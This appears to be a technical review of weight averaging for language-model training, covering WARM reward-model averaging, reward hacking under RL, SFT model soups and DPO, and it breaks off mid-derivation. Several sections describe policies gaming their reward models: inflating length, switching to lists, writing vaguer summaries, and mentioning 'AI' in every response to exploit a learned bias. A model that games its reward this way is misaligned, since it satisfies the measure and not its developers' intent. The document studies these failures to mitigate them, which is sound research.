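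1. They fine-tuned PaLM-XXS, a small Google language model, on good summaries for 12,000 steps. Every reward model started from this one SFT run.
2. They added a scoring layer and trained it alone while the rest of the network stayed fixed, a technique known as linear probing. All the runs began with this same layer. A random layer would cause large, arbitrary changes in the rest of the network early in training, which could push the runs too far apart to average.
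3. They trained ten reward models for 10,000 steps each on the same preference data. The runs differed in data order, learning rate (one of three values between 0.00001 and 0.0001) and dropout, the share of units that training switches off at random (5% or 10%).
4. They started different runs from different checkpoints of the SFT run, at 8,000, 10,000 or 12,000 steps. This adds variety at no extra cost, although starting from a much earlier checkpoint would have hurt accuracy.
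5. They ranked the ten models by accuracy on an out-of-distribution test set and took the equal-weighted average of the best $M$:

$$\phi_{\text{WARM}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i$$

The recipe depends on linear mode connectivity, which the team checked by interpolating between the weights of pairs of runs and scoring the resulting models. These models were at least as accurate as the weighted average of the two endpoints' accuracies. Averaging two checkpoints of a single run, at steps 8,000 and 10,000, helped less. Late checkpoints were too similar, and early ones were too inaccurate.

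The ranking in the last step makes WARM more complicated than its formula. It requires labelled pairs that resemble what policies will write, and the test set contained summaries from several policies, including some already trained with reinforcement learning. The single-model baselines also benefited from this test set, since they were the two best models in the ranking. But a developer without such a test set would have to average all the runs or select them on ordinary validation data, which is a poor predictor of behaviour on unfamiliar text.

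### Why averaging weights might suppress rare features

To a first approximation, averaging the weights of several reward models gives the same scores as averaging their predictions. Ramé and colleagues argue that the remaining difference favours weight averaging when labels are noisy. Their argument uses a toy model with two layers, one that extracts features from the input and one that turns them into a score.

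Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let each feature $j$ have its own vector $z_j$, which appears in the input with the sign of the label. Run $i$ either learns feature $j$, so that $f_{ij} = 1$, or misses it, so that $f_{ij} = 0$. Its scoring layer gives weight to exactly those features that the run has learned. The score is then

$$r_i(x) \approx y\sum_j f_{ij}\cdot f_{ij}\,|z_j|^2$$

with one factor $f_{ij}$ from each layer. Within a single run the repetition makes no difference, because $1\cdot 1 = 1$ and $0\cdot 0 = 0$.

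If $K_j$ of $M$ runs learned feature $j$, a prediction ensemble gives the feature weight $K_j/M$ because it averages the runs' scores. A weight average takes the mean of each of the two layers separately. Each averaged layer contributes a factor of $K_j/M$, so the feature gets weight $(K_j/M)^2$. If each run learns the feature with probability $p_j$, these weights approach $p_j$ and $p_j^2$ as the number of runs grows.

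Take one feature that runs learn with probability 0.9 and another that they learn with probability 0.1. In an ensemble the common feature counts 9 times as much as the rare one. In a weight average of very many runs it counts 81 times as much, since the weights are 0.81 and 0.01. With few runs the contrast is weaker, because the expected weight is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{K_j}{M}\right)^2\right] = p_j^2 + \frac{p_j(1-p_j)}{M}$$

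| Combination | Weight at $p = 0.9$ | Weight at $p = 0.1$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction ensemble, any $M$ | 0.900 | 0.100 | 9 |
| Weight average, $M = 2$ | 0.855 | 0.055 | 15.5 |
| Weight average, $M = 6$ | 0.825 | 0.025 | 33 |
| Weight average, $M = 10$ | 0.819 | 0.019 | 43 |
| Weight average, limit of large $M$ | 0.810 | 0.010 | 81 |

If memorised labels act like rare features and real signs of quality act like common ones, weight averaging should filter out noise better than an ensemble does. By the same logic, a feature's weight in a network with $L$ layers would be $p^L$.

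The toy model is greatly simplified. Its features are orthogonal and nearly noise-free, and a run learns each one completely or not at all. Each run's scoring layer also fits that run's features perfectly, whereas the WARM runs all start from the same scoring layer. If that layer stayed the same in every run, the score would be linear in the averaged features and the weight would return to $p$. Deeper layers could still produce the effect, but the toy model cannot be used to estimate how strong it would be.

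The argument also applies to knowledge that is hard to learn, not just to noise. Averaging reduces the weight of a subtle sign of quality that one run in ten picks up, just as it does for a memorised label, but a crude bias that every run picks up keeps its full weight. If a bias is learned with probability 1 and a real sign of quality with probability 0.5, the bias counts twice as much as the sign in an ensemble and four times as much in a large weight average.

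### The label-corruption test

Ramé and colleagues tested the theory on TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts with pairs of candidate summaries. A larger model, PaLM-L, had labelled the pairs in place of human annotators. The team swapped 25% of the training labels, trained reward models on the corrupted data, and compared the weight average of two models with the prediction ensemble of the same two. The out-of-distribution test used 92,000 pairs of summaries by other models.

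On the training pairs with swapped labels, the weight average agreed with the wrong label less often than the ensemble did, by up to about six percentage points. It was slightly worse than the ensemble on correctly labelled training pairs, about equal or slightly better on validation data, and better on the out-of-distribution pairs. This is what one would expect if weight averaging reduces memorisation, and ensembling does not seem to reduce it as much.

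But the effect on accuracy was small. In the paper's main example, every out-of-distribution accuracy lies between about 70.8% and 71.6%, although the paper describes the weight average as far better on those pairs. With clean labels the two methods were nearly indistinguishable, and averaging two models added less than one point to an accuracy of about 76%. A test on fixed pairs may not show much of the benefit if reward models that perform similarly on such pairs can still push a policy toward different behavior.

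### Best-of-N and reinforcement learning

The team next used the reward models to choose responses and train policies. In best-of-$N$ sampling, a policy generates $N$ responses and the reward model picks one, without changing the policy. In one experiment, the reward models picked from 8 summaries for each of 15,000 posts, and in another, from up to 1,000 summaries for each of 1,000 posts. A larger reward model, correct on 80.1% of the out-of-distribution pairs, supplied the control reward.

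WARM with two members beat both the two-member ensemble and the two best single models, and WARM with six members did better still. With PaLM-L as the judge, WARM's choice beat a randomly chosen summary up to 92.5% of the time. With clean labels, the gain in control reward over the best-ranked single model reached roughly 0.15 in the smaller search and 0.35 in the larger one, where scores in both ran from about 3 to 7. The gains were larger with swapped labels. In the 1,000-summary search on clean labels, the second-ranked single model chose better summaries than the first-ranked one, so picking the right single model is difficult, and averaging partly avoids that choice.

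Meta's use of its reward models for Llama 3 was closer to best-of-$N$ than to reinforcement learning, which can move a policy much further from the original. Best-of-$N$ has a KL divergence from the original policy of about $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or 5.9 for $N = 1{,}000$, while the policies in the WARM experiments reached several hundred.

For reinforcement learning, Ramé and colleagues trained PaLM-XS policies with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO, and a KL penalty. The control reward rose, peaked and then collapsed, as in reward hacking. With WARM, the peak was higher and the collapse came later. After 3,500 steps, the policy trained on a WARM average of six reward models beat the SFT model 99.8% of the time and beat a policy trained on the best single reward model 79.4% of the time. Averaging ten reward models delayed the collapse further but did not raise the peak. Ramé and colleagues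 suspect that the four extra models, which ranked lowest, were too inaccurate to help.

These results are strong evidence that WARM reduces reward hacking in this one setting. However, the 79.4% figure compares a WARM policy trained for 3,500 steps with a single-model policy trained for 3,000, which is reasonable if each policy was near its own best point. The paper reports no spread over repeated reinforcement-learning runs, so it measures stability only as resistance to reward hacking. It leaves open whether policies trained on different WARM models would vary less than policies trained on different single models.

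The ensemble baseline had only two members, to save compute. WARM still did better when it also had only two members, but that comparison used only one pair of reward models. The experiments don't show how a six-member ensemble would have compared with a six-member WARM.

A further problem is that PaLM-L both labelled the training data and decided the win rates. The experiment treats PaLM-L's preferences as the truth, so it shows that WARM recovers them better, but it cannot reveal faults in the policy that those preferences favour. If PaLM-L favours long summaries, for example, the policy may learn to write them, and PaLM-L will then prefer them when it judges the results. The control reward model is only a partial check. Eisenstein and colleagues measured less reward hacking with an evaluator trained on the same preference data as the reward models than with a prompted model that had never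 seen those data.

Averaging could also delay a collapse simply by shrinking the rewards. If it multiplies all rewards by a constant $c$ below 1, then maximising $c\,r - \beta D_{\text{KL}}$ is the same as maximising $r - (\beta/c) D_{\text{KL}}$, which has a stronger KL penalty. The WARM experiments partly rule out this explanation, because WARM reaches a higher control reward at the same KL divergence. The team also tried three penalty strengths and found that WARM worked best with a weaker penalty than a single reward model did. They interpret this as a sign that the policy could safely move further from its starting point.

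### Smoother rewards and steadier training

Ramé and colleagues also connect weight averaging to the stability of policy training itself. A smooth reward changes little when the response changes little. Formally, a reward is Lipschitz with constant $C$ if

$$|r(a) - r(b)| \le C\,d(a,b)$$

for any two inputs $a$ and $b$ at distance $d(a,b)$, where distance between texts would have to mean something like distance between their internal representations. REINFORCE changes the policy in proportion to the reward minus a baseline. If a trivial rewording moves the reward sharply, two nearly identical responses push the policy in different directions, and the updates become noisy. An isolated peak in the reward is also an easy target for reward hacking.

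Averaging reward models should flatten features of the reward that are specific to one run. The slope of an ensemble's score is the mean of its members' slopes, so it shrinks where those slopes point in different directions, as an average of task vectors does. A weight average should behave similarly to first order, and by the $p^2$ argument it might suppress run-specific features further.

This part of the argument is theoretical. The paper cites earlier work on why smooth rewards help reinforcement learning, but it does not measure the smoothness of WARM's scores or the noise in the policy's updates. Its reinforcement-learning curves fit the explanation, but they would look much the same if WARM were simply more accurate on unfamiliar text.

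### Reward-model ensembles and the errors they share

Prediction ensembles of reward models predate WARM, and experiments with them show how much averaging can help. Eisenstein and colleagues compared two kinds of five-member ensemble. In a fine-tuning ensemble, the members shared their pre-trained weights and differed only in the fine-tuning seed, while those in a pre-training ensemble came from separate pre-training runs. In best-of-$N$ summarisation with the largest models, a larger reward model scored the chosen summary above an ordinary SFT summary 85.3% of the time when a single reward model made the selection, 87.3% with a fine-tuning ensemble and 90% with a pre-training ensemble.

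The ranking was the same with reinforcement learning. True quality, as estimated by the larger reward model, fell during training most often with single reward models, less often, but still in many cases, with fine-tuning ensembles, and least often with pre-training ensembles. WARM cannot use the extra diversity of pre-training ensembles, because the reward models it averages must share the same pre-training.

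An ensemble also shows where its members disagree, which a weight average does not. In principle, a developer could lower the reward for responses the members disagree on, but this had little benefit in the experiments. Taking the mean of the five scores usually worked about as well as taking the median or subtracting the standard deviation, and taking the minimum was worse overall.

Even the pre-training ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking. Policies trained to be helpful came to answer in lists about half the time, although only 8% of responses in the preference data were lists. Summaries grew to twice their original length and copied longer passages from the post. When the reward was factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. Far from the training data, the ensemble members shared the same errors,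 so they all rewarded these changes and the mean did too.

### WARM as a baseline on larger models

Two 2025 papers by overlapping teams tested WARM on open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each proposes its own remedy for reward hacking and compares it with existing ones, so neither is a replication. Neither compares WARM directly with a single reward model, but the new method's scores against each allow an indirect comparison.

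In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) introduced InfoRM, a reward model that learns a compressed representation to drop details irrelevant to preference. They trained policies with PPO on dialogue data, and GPT-4 judged the responses on four test sets. The table gives InfoRM's average score against each baseline, counting a tie as half a win. A lower score means a stronger baseline.

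| Base model | Single reward model | Single reward model with KL penalty | WARM | Prediction ensemble (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 74.8 | 62.7 | 71.8 | 68.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 80.6 | 65.2 | 71.2 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.1 | 57.6 | 71.1 | 60.9 |

WARM was better than a single reward model on average by this indirect measure, as the original experiments would suggest. On the helpfulness test, however, it was weaker for Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B, a fourth model in the study. The prediction ensemble was stronger than WARM on all four test sets for each of the three models in the table.

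The KL penalty helped more than averaging. A single reward model with the penalty was a stronger baseline than WARM in every row, mainly because of the two harmlessness test sets, though it was weaker on the helpfulness test. The comparison lists WARM without a penalty, whereas the original experiments always combined the two. A developer would normally use both, but these results do not show how much WARM adds to a well-chosen penalty.

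Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, reached a different ranking, with WARM ahead of a five-member mean ensemble. Their method penalises a change in the policy's final layer that tends to accompany reward hacking. On Llama3-8B it scored 80.8 against PPO with a single reward model, 72.9 against the ensemble and 67.6 against WARM. These scores are again averaged over four test sets, with ties counted as half a win.

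The choice of model or test set alone does not explain the contradiction, because both papers used Llama3-8B and the same helpfulness and harmlessness tests. On both tests, the ensemble scored higher in one paper and WARM scored higher in the other. The papers also shared a first author, a judge and much of their training data. Differences in how the teams set up the baselines, or run-to-run variation, could explain the reversal. WARM's advantage over a single reward model looks more certain than its ranking against an ensemble.

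### A bias that every run learns

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) tested the case in which the theory predicts that averaging will fail, where a model's good answers share an irrelevant trait. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to respond to certain prompts with either good answers that kept mentioning "AI" or poor answers that did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's responses by quality, and the researchers built preference pairs from the best and worst response to each prompt.

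When two responses had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the keyword "AI" 79.4% of the time. But only the preferred response contained the keyword in 41.2% of the preference pairs, while only the rejected one did in 0.12%. A reward model trained on these pairs could therefore raise its accuracy by rewarding the keyword.

To measure the bias, the team wrote 1,000 new pairs of responses that differed mainly in whether they mentioned "AI". An ordinary reward model scored the response with the keyword higher in 76.9% of pairs. WARM did so in 96.8%, the highest share of any reward model tested. During PPO training with WARM, the share of the policy's responses that contained "AI" rose to 100%. It stayed at or below 59% with InfoRM and 67% with RRM, which adds artificial preference pairs to break such correlations. But the policies trained with these two methods also improved much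 less, winning 64% and 70% of comparisons with the starting model, against more than 90% for WARM.

This fits the theory well. In nearly every pair where only one response contained the keyword, that response was the preferred one, so almost any run would learn to reward the keyword. That means $p$ is close to 1 and averaging leaves the bias intact. The keyword raised the average score by 0.61 points in the ordinary reward model and by 0.64 in WARM, while the standard deviation of all scores fell from 1.68 to 0.97. The bias stayed about the same size and the variation around it shrank, so the keyword decided more of the comparisons. If the other differences within a pair behaved like normally distributed noise, averaging about six runs with independent noise would be enough to raise 76.9% to 96.8%.

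The experiment included no prediction ensemble, so it does not show that weight averaging in particular was the cause. An ensemble would also keep a bias that all its members share. A better reward model could not have solved the whole problem either. Hahm and colleagues tried four reward models trained on other data, all of which scored the keyword lower in the matched pairs. Best-of-$N$ sampling with these models still selected more responses with "AI", because those were the policy's better answers.

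Weight averaging would be better suited to a bias that only some runs learn. In another test, the team mixed pairs that linked the keyword to quality into ordinary preference data. The bias grew under best-of-$N$ when these pairs made up 5% of the data, but the team tested only ordinary reward models. Just below 5%, runs might differ in whether they learn to reward the keyword at all, and weight averaging could then suppress the bias.

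## Averaging supervised fine-tuning runs

An SFT soup is meant to cancel chance differences between SFT runs before they carry over into DPO or reinforcement learning.

### What differs between runs

In full fine-tuning, every weight starts from its pre-trained value, so the random seed mainly sets the order of the training examples. LoRA freezes the pre-trained weights and trains small added matrices, and the seed also sets the random starting values of some of those matrices.

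Very little randomness is enough to make runs diverge. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained small language models five times with a new initialisation, five times with a new data order, and five times with both. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076, 0.0072 and 0.0082 respectively. If the variances from the two sources added up, the standard deviation with both would be about 0.0105. Five runs give only a rough estimate, but either source alone seems to produce most of the spread. Runs can differ even with a fixed seed, because hardware and batching change the order of rounding errors.

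How much scores vary between runs depends heavily on the recipe. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026), three seeds of ordinary SFT scored between 52.0% and 52.2% on trivia questions, while four seeds of a more elaborate recipe scored between 66.5% and 69.9%. The three runs in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. In the run that scored 68.7, the model failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two, while the language and length of its reasoning hardly changed. That looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary variation between runs, and a developer would do better to drop such a run than to include its weights in the average.

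Benchmark averages can also hide differences in behaviour. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that the harmfulness score of one small Llama model ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across fine-tuning runs that used the same data but different seeds. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), measures of cognitive bias varied somewhat more across seeds than scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test.

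*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared five seeds on two standard sets of language tasks. No seed was best on every task, so choosing one in advance does not avoid the problem. On three of the tasks, the standard deviation across seeds was between 3.5 and 4.3 points.

The problems a model soup can fix depend on how the averaged runs differ. Runs that differ only in seed have the same expected quality, so averaging them can only cancel chance deviations. Averaging runs with different learning rates also spares the developer from picking one rate, and averaging runs trained on different data may combine their skills.

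### Building and choosing a soup

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Train $k$ runs from the same checkpoint, changing only the things the soup should average over.
2. Score each run on a set of development benchmarks and drop any that clearly failed.
3. Average the weights of some or all of the remaining runs. With $k$ runs there are $2^k - k - 1$ possible uniform soups of two or more members, which is 4 for three runs and 26 for five.
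4. Score these soups on the same benchmarks.
5. Choose one model, either a soup or a single run, and score it once on benchmarks that played no part in the choice.

Averaging the weights takes little time compared with training the extra runs and evaluating the candidates. A developer who decides in advance to average all the runs can skip most of the evaluation and avoid a bias that comes from choosing among candidates.

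### The Tülu 3 comparison

The best-known published test of SFT soups comes from Tülu 3, a family of open models that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, repeated the SFT stage with five seeds at 8 billion parameters and three at 70 billion, then averaged runs with equal or other fixed weights using the tool mergekit. The scores are averages over 12 development benchmarks:

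| Model | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 42 (default) | 59.9 | 71.8 |
| Seed 123 | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| Seed 456 | 59.8 | 72.6 |
| Seed 789 | 59.8 | – |
| Seed 1011 | 59.8 | – |
| Mean of the single runs | 59.9 | 71.5 |
| Best soup | 60.2 (seeds 42 and 123) | 72.5 (seeds 123 and 456) |

At 8B the five runs were within 0.3 points of each other, with a standard deviation of 0.13, so there was almost no variation for a soup to reduce. The best soup scored 0.1 points above the best run. At 70B the standard deviation was 1.3 points, though three runs give a poor estimate of it. The best soup scored 0.1 points below the best run but 1.0 above the mean of the runs. It combined the best and worst runs and scored 1.2 points above their average, which is consistent with their errors partly cancelling.

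Lambert and colleagues concluded that the best soup does not always outperform the best single run, and they released the best single run at each size. That was a sensible choice on these scores. They had already completed all the runs by then, each of which took 3,200 GPU-hours at 70B, and there is little reason to prefer a soup that only ties with the best run.

At 70B, the soup still beat the default-seed run, which scored 71.8 and would have been the team's only model if it had trained just once. But the table lists only the best soup at each size and does not state how many the team tried. Selection raised the scores of both the best soup and the best run.

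### How selection inflates a score

An example with invented scores shows the problem. Suppose a developer trains three runs, builds all four possible soups, and scores everything on a development benchmark and later on a fresh one:

| Model (invented scores) | Development | Fresh |
|---|---|---|
| Run A | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| Run B | 71.0 | 70.8 |
| Run C | 72.6 | 71.3 |
| Soup of A and B | 71.5 | 71.6 |
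| Soup of A and C | 72.1 | 71.9 |
| Soup of B and C | 72.9 | 71.7 |
| Soup of A, B and C | 72.0 | 71.8 |

On the development benchmark, the soup of all three runs beats the average run (71.3) but not the best run (72.6). The average run is the relevant comparison for a developer who would otherwise train once, and the best run is the relevant comparison for one who would otherwise train three times and keep the best.

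The developer picks the soup of B and C, which beats the average run by 1.6 points on the development benchmark but by only 0.6 on the fresh one. Run C's lead also shrinks, from 1.3 points to 0.2. Nobody chose the soup of all three for its score, so its lead is 0.7 points on both benchmarks.

The size of this effect is easy to estimate when all the candidates are equally good. If each score contains a measurement error with standard deviation $s$, and the errors of any two candidates have correlation $\rho$, the highest of $N$ scores overstates true quality by about

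$$m_N\, s\,\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

where $m_N$ is again the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws. For the 26 soups of five runs, $m_N$ is about 2. With $s = 0.5$ points, the best soup would look a full point too good if the errors were independent. Soups that share members make many of the same mistakes on the same questions, so a correlation of 0.8 is more plausible, and then the inflation is about 0.4 points. That is still larger than most of the gains that people report for SFT soups.

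Picking the best single run has the same flaw. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reports many runs of models such as BERT. The best run's validation score was substantially higher than the expected score of a single run, especially on small datasets. Part of such a lead reflects real differences between runs, and the rest is measurement error. If the two contribute equally to the variance of the scores, the best run should keep about half its lead on fresh data.

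### Seed soups fixed in advance

Two experiments from late 2026 avoid most of this bias, because they report soups without picking the best one. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) describes a 3.2-billion-parameter reranker, a model that sorts search results by relevance. The team fine-tuned it four times on relevance labels, with a loss that compares relevant and irrelevant passages instead of the next-token loss. Three of the runs shared a seed and differed only in hardware or batching. The team averaged the weights from all four runs equally and released the result.

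On five test sets from the TREC Deep Learning track, the soup's mean ranking score was 0.641, against 0.640 for the average run. On seven sets from the BEIR collection, it was 0.547 against 0.544, and higher than any single run's mean. The standard deviation between runs was 0.001 for both means, and the team describes the gains as close to noise. But the gains are consistent, with the soup scoring above the average run on ten of the twelve test sets, level on one and slightly below on one. When the team later compared other training choices, it used a single run as the baseline because comparing single runs with a soup would have been unfair.

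*Altair-Nidhogg* (Khan, Kumar R and Akhil P, 2026) reports a more thorough test on a much smaller model, Laya, which has 421 million parameters and picks an answer from a list of options without writing text. One training run takes about five minutes, so the team could train four seeds of a plain recipe and evaluate all 11 possible soups. They also averaged pairs of runs from a second recipe, whose data included examples with rewritten option names.

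| Recipe and test | Runs per soup | Mean of members (%) | Mean of soups (%) | Gain in points (95% interval) | Best single run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, general accuracy | 2 | 92.1 | 92.5 | +0.4 (−0.2 to +0.9) | 92.6 |
| Plain, general accuracy | 3 | 92.1 | 93.0 | +0.8 (0.0 to +1.6) | 92.6 |
| Plain, general accuracy | 4 | 92.1 | 92.5 | +0.3 (−0.6 to +1.3) | 92.6 |
| Renamed options, general accuracy | 2 | 92.6 | 93.7 | +1.1 (+0.6 to +1.7) | 93.0 |
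| Renamed options, swapped-name test | 2 | 83.4 | 85.0 | +1.6 (+0.8 to +2.5) | 85.9 |

Khan and colleagues conclude from the plain recipe that a seed soup does no harm but does not measurably help. The gain should grow with the number of members, but the soup of all four gained less than the soups of three, so differences of this size are probably noise. With renamed options, the soups were clearly better than their members on both tests, though they still fell short of the best run on the swapped-name test. The intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for random variation between training runs, and the paper does not correct for its many comparisons.

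The experiment also tests whether such soups help merely by moving the weights back towards the starting model. The task vectors of the plain runs had a cosine of about 0.42, so the mean of four is about 75% as long as one of them. When the team interpolated a single run back to 70% of its length, accuracy dropped from 92.6% to 91.9%, whereas the four-run soup scored 92.5%. Shrinkage therefore doesn't seem to explain the soup's accuracy, although the gap between the soup and the shortened run is only four or five of the 743 questions.

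Selection can also make averaging look worse than it is. Along the line between two plain runs, Khan and colleagues found an accuracy barrier of 0.7 points, with an interval from 0.1 to 1.5. They measured it as the drop to the lowest of nine scores along the line. Because the scores are noisy, the lowest will usually be below the endpoints even when the true accuracy is the same all along the line. The lowest score was also a tenth of the way along, whereas a true barrier would more likely be near the middle.

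### Runs trained on different data

Developers often have SFT runs on different data mixes left over from earlier experiments. Khan and colleagues tested this case with four specialist models, each trained on the plain data plus one extra kind of example: rewritten option names, a set of human-resources categories, misleading instructions planted in the text, or long padded inputs.

The equal-weight average of the four specialists reached 94.3% general accuracy, 1.3 points above their mean. But it kept only 52% of the gains the specialists had made over the plain recipe on their own skills. Training one model on all the data achieved 120% of those gains with one seed and 116% with another, and required fewer than half as many training examples as the four specialists combined. The advantage of averaging is that a developer can add another specialist later without retraining on everything.

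The gain in general accuracy may have little to do with the extra data. Khan and colleagues compared changes from the same recipe across seeds and estimated that the recipe accounted for only about 3% of the squared length of a specialist's difference from the plain model, with seed noise accounting for the rest. By that estimate, averaging these specialists is largely like averaging runs that differ only in their seeds.

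The average was also still sensitive to the random seed. When the team replaced only the renamed-options specialist with one trained by the same recipe on another seed, the average kept from 46% to 55% of the gains. All these tests used synthetic questions labeled by a language model, so the figures may not carry over to larger models or real tasks.

### Averages made before SFT

A developer can also average before SFT and fine-tune the result once. *Trajectory Soup* tested this in mid-training, a stage between pre-training and SFT that adds specialised data. Its main experiment trained three branches of a model with 7.9 billion parameters, of which 1.3 billion are active for each token. The branches differed in data order, or in learning rate and batch size. The team averaged the best four checkpoints of each branch, then averaged the three results. As baselines, it averaged 12 checkpoints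 within each branch, or only the branches' final checkpoints. Every model then went through the same SFT procedure. The benchmarks before and after SFT are different, so only scores within a column are comparable:

| Starting model | Score before SFT | Score after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline branch | 68.55 | 60.67 |
| Branch with another data order | 68.46 | 61.11 |
| Branch with another learning rate and batch size | 68.34 | 60.67 |
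| Average of three final checkpoints | 68.67 | 61.23 |
| Trajectory Soup, total tokens matched to one branch | 68.72 | 61.39 |
| Trajectory Soup, three full branches | 68.96 | 61.52 |

The baseline branch had the best mid-training score, but after SFT it scored 0.44 points below the branch with a different data order. The averages still outscored all three branches, so averaging removed the need to guess which branch would fine-tune best.

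The change in the branches' ranking depends on how the six category scores are weighted, though. It appears in the overall score after SFT but not in a plain mean. The averages lead under both weightings, but the lead is small. The full version beat the best branch by 0.41 points, and the team reports no spread between seeds for the SFT runs. The full version also used three times as many mid-training tokens as one branch, and with tokens matched, the lead was 0.28 points. The team used validation accuracy both to rank checkpoints and to choose the configuration it reported, and acknowledges that this makes the selection and the reported score partly dependent.

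Averaging at this point improves the starting model for SFT, but it doesn't directly reduce the randomness of the SFT run that follows. To reduce that, a developer would have to average the weights from several SFT runs.

### The mean score and the spread

The SFT experiments agree fairly well on the mean score. A seed soup usually scores higher than its average member, by a few tenths of a point in most cases and about a point in the better ones. It roughly ties with its best member. A soup is therefore attractive to a developer who already has several runs, but the gain hardly justifies training runs just to average them.

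There is less evidence on run-to-run variation. Khan and colleagues found that two plain runs gave different answers to 9.5% of 1,065 test questions. A soup of two runs differed from each of its members on 5.2% of the questions, and the soup of four differed from each of its members on 6.5%. So a soup is a compromise between its members, as any midpoint would be. These figures do not directly show how often two soups built from separate runs would agree.

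The results allow a rough estimate of how often two soups would disagree, because disagreement in this experiment was approximately proportional to the distance between the models' weights. If the runs' deviations are independent, two soups of two separate runs each are 71% as far apart as two single runs, and would disagree on about 7% of the questions. Two soups of four would disagree on about 5%. This reduction matches the variance formula, and would be useful even without a gain in accuracy, for instance to a developer who wants successive versions of a model to behave alike.

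A test of this should also compare averaging with picking the best of several runs, which narrows the spread too. For three normally distributed scores, the highest has a standard deviation about 75% of that of a single score. Distinguishing the two methods would take many runs, because the spread estimated from a few runs is imprecise. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the standard deviation across three seeds was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7.

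## Averaging preference-tuned models

DPO starts from the finished SFT model, and with the wrong settings it makes that model worse. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues tried length-normalised DPO, which divides each response's log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response, with different values of $\beta$, learning rates and numbers of epochs. The best settings raised the average benchmark score from the SFT model's 55.7 to 57.3, and the worst lowered it to 46.8. By comparison, the team's five SFT seeds at 8 billion parameters stayed within 0.3 points of one another. Developers who average several DPO models hope to depend less on finding the right settings.

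### Why the settings matter so much

For a single preference pair, the quantity inside DPO's logistic function is the margin:

$$u = \beta\,\big(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

The gradient from a preference pair is scaled by $\sigma(-u)$, where $u$ is the margin. This factor is 0.5 at the start of training, about 0.05 at a margin of 3, and never zero, so widening the gap between the two responses always lowers the loss. If the model can order every training pair correctly, the loss has no minimum at any finite weights, and the weights keep moving throughout training. Where they end up depends on the learning rate, the number of epochs and $\beta$, because a margin of 3 requires a gap of 30 between the log-ratios when $\beta = 0.1$ but only 6 when $\beta = 0.5$.

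The gap between the preferred and rejected responses can widen even as the preferred response becomes less probable. Suppose one run raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 1 and lowers that of the rejected response by 3, while another run lowers them by 1 and 5. The gap is 4 in both runs, so the loss is the same, but in the second run the preferred response is only 37% as probable as it was. The lost probability goes to other responses, which the pair gives no information about. According to the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a Polish language model, this drop is a particular risk when the two responses differ only slightly.

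Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, analyse where the weights go, using an approximation in which margins change linearly with the weights. If $\Phi_i$ is the gradient of pair $i$'s margin at the start of training, the total change in the weights after training time $T$ is

$$\Delta\theta = \sum_i A_i\,\Phi_i, \qquad A_i = \int_0^T \sigma(-u_i(t))\,dt$$

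Each $A_i$ sums the influence of one pair over the whole run. Easy pairs soon contribute little, so the pairs that stay difficult eventually make up most of the sum. In small GPT-2 models, the top tenth of pairs accounted for about 11% of the total at first and 40 to 44% after 1,000 epochs. In models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the concentration appeared within three epochs. If the model can order all pairs correctly, the direction of $\Delta\theta$ eventually settles, while its length keeps growing.

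This suggests a limit to what averaging can do. Pairs with wrong labels are probably among those that stay difficult, and every run on the same data would give them extra weight. Runs on different versions of the data, such as those Meta averaged for Llama 3, should share fewer errors.

In the linear picture, the data mostly determine the direction in which the weights move, and settings such as the number of epochs determine how far they move. Averaging and interpolation also change that distance, so their effects are hard to distinguish from those of a better-chosen $\beta$ or a shorter run.

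### Changes to the loss

Meta changed the DPO loss for Llama 3 in two ways and credits both with stabilising training. The first change excludes formatting tokens, such as those that mark the end of a response, from the loss. These tokens appear in both the preferred and the rejected response, so the standard DPO loss pushes the probability of the same token up and down at once. Meta suspected that this conflict led the model to repeat text at the end of a response or to stop abruptly. The second change adds the ordinary next-token loss on the preferred response, with a weight of 0.2, which keeps that response from becoming less probable.

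Meta claims that the two loss changes made Llama 3's preference training more stable, but it doesn't claim this for model averaging. Any stability in that training is therefore evidence for the loss changes, not for averaging.

The Bielik team took a similar route with DPO-Positive, a variant that subtracts a penalty from the margin:

$$2.5\,\max\big(0,\,-h_\theta(x,y_w)\big)$$

The penalty is zero as long as the preferred response is at least as probable as it is under the reference policy, while Meta's additional term keeps pushing that probability up throughout training. Either change acts on every run, so it can correct a fault that all runs share. The Bielik team also averaged models, but only after training them with the corrected loss.

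### What an average of DPO models approximates

The derivation of DPO gives a simple interpretation of such an average. Each tuned policy $\pi_i$ corresponds to an implicit reward $r_i(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_i(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. Take $k$ runs with the same $\beta$ and the same reference policy, and ask which policy would be optimal for the mean of their rewards. The closed form of the optimal policy gives

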